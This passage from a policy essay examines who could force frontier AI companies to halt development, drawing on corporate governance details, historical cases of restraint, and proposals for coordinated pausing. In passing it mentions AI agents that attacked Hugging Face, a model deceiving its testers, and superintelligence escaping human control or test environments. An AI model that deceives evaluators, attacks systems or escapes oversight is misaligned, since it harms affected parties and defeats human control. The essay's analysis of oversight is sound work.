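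Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that they want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a court granted the order and took "ensure" literally, OpenAI would have to stop that work until somebody solved alignment, while Anthropic and Google could continue.

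## Who inside the company can force a halt?

No court has yet ordered a frontier AI company to stop, and company law leaves the decision largely to the directors. A halt therefore depends on who sits on the board, who appointed them, and whether anyone will carry out the board's decision.

A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget, and can reserve certain decisions for itself or a committee. Directors who wanted to stop a training run could refuse to pay for the chips, or require a board vote before any run above a certain cost. They could also make a committee's approval a condition of every release. But directors work part-time and rely on managers for most of what they know about the company. Shareholders have less direct power, because they elect directors but normally can't order the company to withhold a product.

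Dismissal is the strongest of these powers because directors can use it on a chief executive who ignores the others. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023.

### How OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman

On paper, few boards have been freer to act against a company's financial interests than OpenAI's was at that time. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the subsidiary selling the products, and the subsidiary's investors had no say in choosing directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

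On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. Greg Brockman lost his post as board chair and resigned from the company the same day.

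Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who was OpenAI's chief executive for two days. Two months earlier Shear had publicly favoured a drastic slowdown, writing that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, people should aim for a 1 or 2.

On Monday Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Gioino reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. In a letter, they demanded that the directors resign and noted that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Sutskever also signed it, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

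### The reasons that came out later

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes one such occasion. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

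More came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about the dismissal for at least a year. According to Gioino, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them.

In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety. The firm also found that his conduct had not required the directors to remove him. Shear, too, denied that any specific disagreement about safety was the cause.

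These accounts are more consistent than they seem. The directors doubted they could believe what Altman told them about any model. They weren't trying to stop a particular one, but directors who can't trust their information won't know when to order a halt.

### Why legal power wasn't enough

The same review found that the directors had acted within their authority. They lost because everybody else could leave. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, and Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the people, the computing power and the rights to carry on. If the directors had held out, the staff would probably have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, a much larger company with no nonprofit in charge.

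Sutskever testified that when executives warned the company would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. That view is defensible for a charity meant to benefit humanity. But destroying the company would have done little for the mission if the same people had gone on to build the same systems at Microsoft.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. A long halt would threaten their shares even more.

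Jesse Fried of Harvard told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman stayed, while the directors who worried most about safety left, as did several leading researchers. Fried's description is fair, but I think the episode is weaker evidence about safety halts than it looks. The directors never told the staff what Altman had done. They had no lasting successor ready, and Mira Murati, whom they first put in charge, soon sided with Altman. They also had no alarming test result to publish. Employees might have reacted differently if they had just read that their newest model deceived its testers. The directors did get Altman to agree to the review and to stay off the board until the following March.

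Before announcing a halt, a board that wants it to last would need evidence it can show the staff, a successor willing to enforce the decision, and contracts that don't let a partner continue with the same technology.

### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

Since the restructuring, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has been called the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

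Ordinarily, a group of OpenAI staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in after that. In 2023, the directors' main option was to dismiss the chief executive. The current arrangement is an improvement because employees are much less likely to revolt over a delayed product than over losing their leader.

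The agreement explicitly gives the committee power over releases. If the committee blocked one, OpenAI could still use the model internally to help build the next model. If Altman opposed stopping a training run, the company's board would have to order the halt, or the Foundation would have to replace that board. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show how readily the committee would act, because that model failed the company's own standards, and the committee's special power applies to models that meet them.

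Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise the business and run it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried makes the harsher claim that Altman selected the current board.

The Foundation also has money at stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's expected valuation in March at $852 billion, which would make a 26% holding worth about $220 billion. If a halt cut the company's value in half, the charity would lose about $110 billion that it could have given away. A conscientious director might see that as a reason to continue, even with nothing to gain personally.

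Two people are better placed to resist. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board and the committee in September 2026, and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" as a result, according to Axios. So one member of the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases openly holds the belief that makes a halt worth considering, though he would still have to persuade his colleagues.

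Musk's lawsuit might have changed this structure. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had funded OpenAI, but a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. That leaves the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware as the main outside constraint. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share sale, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked to loosen the agreement.

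### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Anthropic is now a public company. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, raising about $79 billion for the company before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the sale was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, has places for five trustees. Its single special share lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors but carries no vote on other shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. So they can't veto a release themselves.

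The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also have some weaker powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the original design entitled them to advance notice of certain major decisions by the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trustees' closest thing to a veto is probably the power to withhold approval from a risk report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, but that power comes from a policy that Anthropic can rewrite.

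To stop a release that Amodei wanted, the trustees would need their four directors to outvote the other three, and they could replace any of the four who refused. In October 2026 they would have struggled to win that vote, because one of the four seats had been empty since May. The Trust's remaining directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei would have won if the board had split evenly over a halt that month. The trustees would have had to fill their empty seat before they could stop him.

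Even with a full board, a contested release might not come before the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such questions. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The four current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good governance rather than AI safety. They may be good judges of what they are told, but none is known for alignment research, so they would have to rely on Anthropic's scientists or outside evaluators to recognise a dangerous model. In June, after Anthropic had restricted Mythos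 Preview, Fried said the arrangement still hadn't been tested.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the share sale, outsiders didn't know how large a majority of investors could dissolve the Trust. loops found no procedure for this in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished on 7 October.

The share sale gave Anthropic's founders much more power. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The prospectus therefore created another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Amodei and six co-founders hold it through a jointly owned company. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

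Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority of the founders agrees, their votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. According to Rijo, an amended prospectus on 2 November did not change any of this in substance.

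Employees other than the founders also get a class of shares that carries votes on a few limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these in September as tie-breaking votes on some corporate questions. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Public reporting on the prospectus doesn't establish what majority of employees would be needed to do so.

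If he is right, Anthropic's founders and employees matter more to a halt than outside investors do. Those investors hold at most 49.9% of the general vote and can't outvote the founders if the founders are united. But founders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and at Anthropic they could vote instead.

If Amodei and three other founders wanted a halt, public shareholders couldn't outvote them. The Trust's directors could still dismiss Amodei and appoint someone who would continue. That would be a strange use of a safety body, but they might do it if they thought a halt would let reckless rivals take the lead. If the trustees wanted a halt and the founders didn't, the directors could order one, and the founders would have to win over the employees to reverse it.

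The founders who would make these choices each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which weakens but does not remove the personal motive to continue. Suppliers also have influence. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud service. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, but as a creditor owed that much money, Google could make a long halt very difficult.

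### Companies that founders control

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent of the Foundation or the Trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes and is its chair and chief executive. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. Musk held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes in 2025. The company has since merged with xAI and sold shares to the public, which may have changed that figure but is unlikely to have ended his control.

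Pichai runs Alphabet, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on its board and together hold slightly more than half the shareholder votes. Brin told Google's AI staff in early 2025 that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and urged them to work longer hours, so he probably would not call for a halt.

Hassabis has even less formal power, because he runs a subsidiary that Alphabet owns outright. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a legal structure with more independence, and that Google had refused. If Hassabis wanted to stop a training run and Pichai disagreed, Hassabis could argue or resign.

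| Company | Who could stop a release the chief executive wants? | Who could replace a chief executive who halts? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The company's board, unless the Foundation replaces it |
| Anthropic | The board, if the Trust's four directors agree | The board; founders and employees may be able to overrule the Trust's directors |
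| Alphabet | The board, or Page and Brin by changing the board | The board, with Page and Brin's support |
| Meta | Nobody for long, if Zuckerberg resists | Nobody for long, if Zuckerberg resists |
| SpaceX | Nobody for long, if Musk resists | Nobody for long, if Musk resists |

Founder control makes a halt easier if the founder wants one and nearly impossible if he doesn't. Musk is freer to act on his estimate of the danger than anyone else who has given a figure. Neither he nor Zuckerberg can plausibly say that shareholders would force him to continue. Altman and Pichai could say so more plausibly, because others can dismiss them.

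### What employees could do

The revolt at OpenAI brought back a chief executive, but employees could use the same power to stop a project, even without seats on the board. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract.

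Stopping frontier development this way would be harder. Google could give up one contract without much loss, but better models are the main thing Anthropic and OpenAI have to sell. OpenAI's staff could also threaten to leave in 2023 knowing that Microsoft had promised them the same work at another company. People who refused to train a model because it was too dangerous couldn't move to another frontier company without helping to build something similar.

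Still, a company can't quickly replace the relatively few people who know how to carry out its largest training runs. If enough of them refused together, they could probably delay a run regardless of what the board or the founders wanted. Their power is likely to shrink as AI takes over more of the research, and a company that reached full recursive self-improvement could keep going after its researchers walked out.

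## What happened when leaders in other fields faced the choice?

In 1939 a group of physicists tried to stop the publication of research that could lead to an atomic bomb, but failed within weeks. When a group of biologists asked their whole field to stop certain experiments in 1974, everyone did. Decisions about a refrigerant, a space shuttle and a painkiller show how companies behave when stopping would lose them sales or annoy a customer.

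### Nuclear fission and the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned in January 1939 that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard feared that Germany would build one. He had no job and no authority over anyone, so the most he could do was try to stop publication. When he raised this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

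By mid-March both men had found that fission does release neutrons. Fermi thought scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he accepted a delay when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Szilard's friends then won support from leading British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of America's main physics journal. Physicists would still submit their papers to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would wait to print them.

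The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. In early April Joliot cabled that he would keep publishing. He believed in open science, and he needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power research. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. Joliot assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem and that somebody else would publish anyway. This mistaken belief helped to defeat the plan. Weart found that only Columbia was doing similar experiments, and Columbia was willing to wait. After Joliot's decision, Columbia published too. Joliot's new results prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

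Secrecy worked a year later, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. Fermi had already reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it wouldn't, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. This may well have slowed the German project, but the Americans did not halt their own work and went on to build the bomb.

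Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined that work at Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he resigned after learning, towards the end of the year, that Germany had given up long before. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He could withdraw only his own labour, and the work continued without him. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) adds that he faced accusations of spying and could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His resignation therefore could not persuade them, whereas Coxon could explain his to millions of people.

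Szilard tried again in 1945 with a petition to President Truman about the use of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August, and it never reached Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague telephoned to object. By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it easy for many laboratories to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA.

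Berg and six colleagues met in April 1974. That July, they and a few others asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that can copy itself. They didn't know whether either kind was dangerous. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a fiercely competitive field whose members also worried that safety measures would use up their research money. Many protested, yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium.

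The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists from thirteen countries met at Asilomar in California. James Watson, who had signed the appeal, now wanted to end it without strict rules. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment made somebody ill. The scientists became more determined to agree on their own rules, and the next day all but four or five voted to resume work under safeguards, with some experiments still off limits. Within a day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, adopted the rules for every federally funded laboratory.

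The pause required little of researchers, who had plenty of other work to do. It covered a few experiments, and everyone knew that a conference would reconsider it within months. Biologists also had little reason to cheat, because they earned their reputations by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. In 1939 the same desire for credit had worked against Szilard, who wanted to stop publication.

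Berg thinks the pause succeeded because the researchers raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an organised opposition could form. He doubts the same approach would work where there are strong economic interests or deep moral disagreement, and AI involves both.

None of the feared harms appeared in the following thirty years, so the moratorium may have prevented nothing. That doesn't make it a mistake, because nobody could have known this in 1974 and the delay lasted only seven months.

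### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a critical paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, reprints this statement and quotes the company's chairman dismissing the ozone theory two weeks later as "a science fiction tale".

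DuPont had left itself to decide which evidence was reputable. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company helped pay for research while warning that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. In 1980 it helped organise a trade group to oppose further regulation. When estimates of ozone loss fell soon afterwards, DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

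Johnson Wax, one of the industry's customers, moved much faster, announcing in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large consumer companies followed, and the American government then phased out most aerosol uses. But European producers carried on, and after the American ban, US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market to foreign rivals.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing production of CFCs would do serious damage, and the company backed international limits. It also had commercial reasons, since CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000, after American officials assured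 it that the terms would not favour European producers.

In March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company did not intend to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later it announced a complete phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports. In between, a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had effectively made its choice in 1986, when it saw that its future lay in substitutes.

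DuPont did keep its promise, almost thirteen years after making it. By then a treaty bound its competitors, and DuPont expected to have something more profitable to sell. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. His statement has the same weakness as DuPont's advertisement, because the company that would lose money by stopping decides whether the evidence is good enough.

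### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, heard that it would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's launch. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters. Hot gas had leaked past some of the rings on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers feared that colder, stiffer rings would seal too slowly. Thiokol advised NASA, its customer, not to launch below 53°F.

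That advice was enough to stop the launch. George Hardy of NASA said that he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against it. Testimony published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how the advice changed. NASA's managers called the evidence about cold inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before and that NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation.

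Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that night he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument, and nobody had invited a safety specialist to the call. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with losing a crew and a shuttle, and no competitor was about to launch in NASA's place. Thiokol gave in because its customer was displeased and because the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to stop. Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 shifted the burden in a similar way, whereas OpenAI rightly kept it on those who wanted to proceed when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

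### The Tylenol recall

At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had laced with cyanide. Tylenol had 35% of the American market for such drugs and brought in 15% to 20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982). By the next morning the company knew that the poisoned capsules came from two factories, so the tampering had almost certainly happened in Chicago and was not its fault.

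James Burke, the chairman, wanted a national recall anyway. The FBI objected that this would show the poisoner he was winning, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared it would spread panic. The FDA changed its mind after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, and Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of about $100 million.

One competitor began making its own version of the drug around the clock, and Tylenol's market share fell to 7%. Johnson & Johnson brought the capsules back about two months later in sealed packages, and within a year Tylenol's share had recovered to about 30%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). The government soon required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines, so competitors had to pay for it too.

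Burke told Moore that the decision would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company. Alphabet could likewise rely on income from its other businesses during a halt, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models.

The recall was also less complete than its reputation suggests. Johnson & Johnson replaced capsules with solid "caplets" only after another woman died from a poisoned capsule in 1986. The woman's mother called the change "three years too late", according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*.

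### Which conditions AI companies share

Famous cases can show how restraint succeeds or fails, but not how often, because they are a biased sample. Business schools teach the Tylenol recall because the company recovered, and pay less attention to recalls that ruined the seller. If Challenger's seals had held, as they had on 24 earlier flights, few people would have heard of the engineers' objections. Products that companies quietly abandoned leave little trace, and nobody would survive to write the history of a technology that killed everyone.

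| Case | Who had to stop | Could others see cheating? | Substitute | Rule binding others | Traceable harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | Yes | None | None | None yet | Failed |
| Fission papers, 1940 | American laboratories | Yes | Publication later, with credit | Journals' own rule | None yet | Held |
| Recombinant DNA | One research field | Usually | Other experiments | Funders' rules, after the pause | None found | Held |
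| CFCs, 1975–85 | A few large producers | Yes | Too expensive to sell | American aerosol ban only | Disputed | Failed |
| CFCs, from 1986 | A few large producers | Yes | In development | Treaty | Increasingly clear | Held |
| Challenger | One contractor | No rivals | A warmer day | No rivals | Only afterwards | Failed |
| Tylenol | One company | Not needed | Tablets, then sealed capsules | Packaging rule, after the recall | Within days | Held |

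AI partly meets the condition of having few actors. Three American companies lead and only a handful of others are close, far fewer than the laboratories Berg had to persuade. However, Joliot's refusal shows that one holdout can be enough to defeat an agreement to hold back, and freely downloadable models are close behind those of the leading companies.

Cheating on a halt would be much harder to detect than it was in 1974, when biologists had to publish their work to benefit from it. Outsiders notice when an AI company releases a model, but the company can train a stronger one in private and use it to build the next. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may help, though they see only what each company allows.

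A company can find a substitute for a single release. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within two months, much as Johnson & Johnson had sealed bottles. But a company that halted frontier development would have no such substitute, because no safer product would bring in comparable revenue. This is probably the most serious difference between frontier AI and the other cases. In every case where restraint held, the people who stopped still had something worthwhile to do or sell. Having an alternative isn't enough, though, since Thiokol had an easy one in the Challenger case and didn't take it.

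No law requires every frontier AI company to stop at a stated level of danger, and no treaty binds both American and Chinese developers. The biologists and Johnson & Johnson acted before there were rules, and the rules that followed spread the burden to others. DuPont announced its phase-out only after governments had signed a treaty.

Harm from AI is traceable only when it is small, as when the attack on Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI's agents. The ozone hole was a visible warning that came while governments could still act, but they might not have time to act if a superintelligence escaped human control. An AI leader may therefore have to stop before anyone has died. The biologists did that in 1974, though they gave up only a few experiments for a few months.

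## Can AI companies stop together?

A company that halts alone falls behind its rivals, but if they all halt at once, each keeps its place. A leader can therefore promise to stop if the company's rivals do too. The company gives up almost nothing by making this promise while rivals refuse. If they accept, it gives up progress and some revenue, but it loses ground only to developers outside the agreement.

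Anthropic came close to making such a promise in June 2026. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out what Anthropic thinks is still missing. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic proposed no answers to those last three questions, and because "we expect that we would" is a forecast, the company could decline to pause without breaking a promise.

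### What would make the promise hold

An agreement to stop needs a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a model escaping its test environment or doing a stated share of AI research without human help. If the trigger is only that the risk has become too high, each leader can deny that it has. The companies also need a way to commit together, or each will wait for the others. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. AI companies could similarly sign a pledge that binds nobody until a named group has signed.

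Verifying that companies have stopped is harder, because a company can train a model in private. Evaluators working inside the company could check how its chips are used, though they might miss computing power rented elsewhere. Governments could go further by tracking AI chips and capping the computing power anyone may use for a training run.

An agreement also needs a penalty for cheating, and the threat that the other companies will resume may be enough. In the earlier two-company prisoner's dilemma, a joint halt was worth 0.71 to each company, and racing while the other halted was worth 0.85. If inspectors catch the cheating early and the other company resumes, both are racing again, which is worth only 0.60 to each. Cheating therefore leaves a company worse off on average if the chance of early detection is above about 56%. If that chance is only 30%, the agreement also needs a fine of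 about a fifth of what winning is worth. For a company that values winning at $1 trillion, the fine would be about $200 billion, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Better inspection looks like a much easier way to deter cheating.

### An early design

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead considers the most developed plan of its kind. It has five steps:

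1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

Under this scheme, OpenAI would presumably have told its rivals and stopped work on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Google would have stopped work on comparable systems until somebody understood the cause of the attack. Such a pause is narrower than a halt in frontier development, so companies lose less by it, and every company knows what would end it.

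The scheme's weakness is that a company can avoid pausing by testing its models leniently. In one version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In another, the companies sign a formal agreement. In a third, each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Using a common auditor is the best of these safeguards against lenient testing, but someone would still have to decide which models count as similar.

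### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

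CBS News' headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, overstates this request. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who have more influence over the pace of research than almost anyone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

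Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
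2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. That is a sensible place to start, because rivals can't rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. But evaluators who find that a company is going too fast may have no power to slow it.

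Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the proposals the same day. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) described this as a joint call for a pause, though neither Amodei nor Altman was proposing to stop. OpenAI had gone somewhat further days earlier, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to work for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News. None of these leaders named a trigger for slowing down or a penalty for failing to, so nobody could have told afterwards whether they had kept their word.

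President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and said that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he nevertheless brought executives to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

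- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalty, names no enforcer, and doesn't specify a level of danger at which anyone must stop. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks before he signed, but the accord doesn't include one. The companies' agreement to meet regularly and set safety standards may be its most useful provision for a later joint halt.

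In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, is also quoted, and he credits Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks wanted the companies to regulate themselves, but Amodei wanted something that could bind his competitors.

### What Amodei proposed in November

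On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for federal legislation. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that these would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares the principles with what Anthropic was already doing or now said it would do alone.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a risk report every three to six months |
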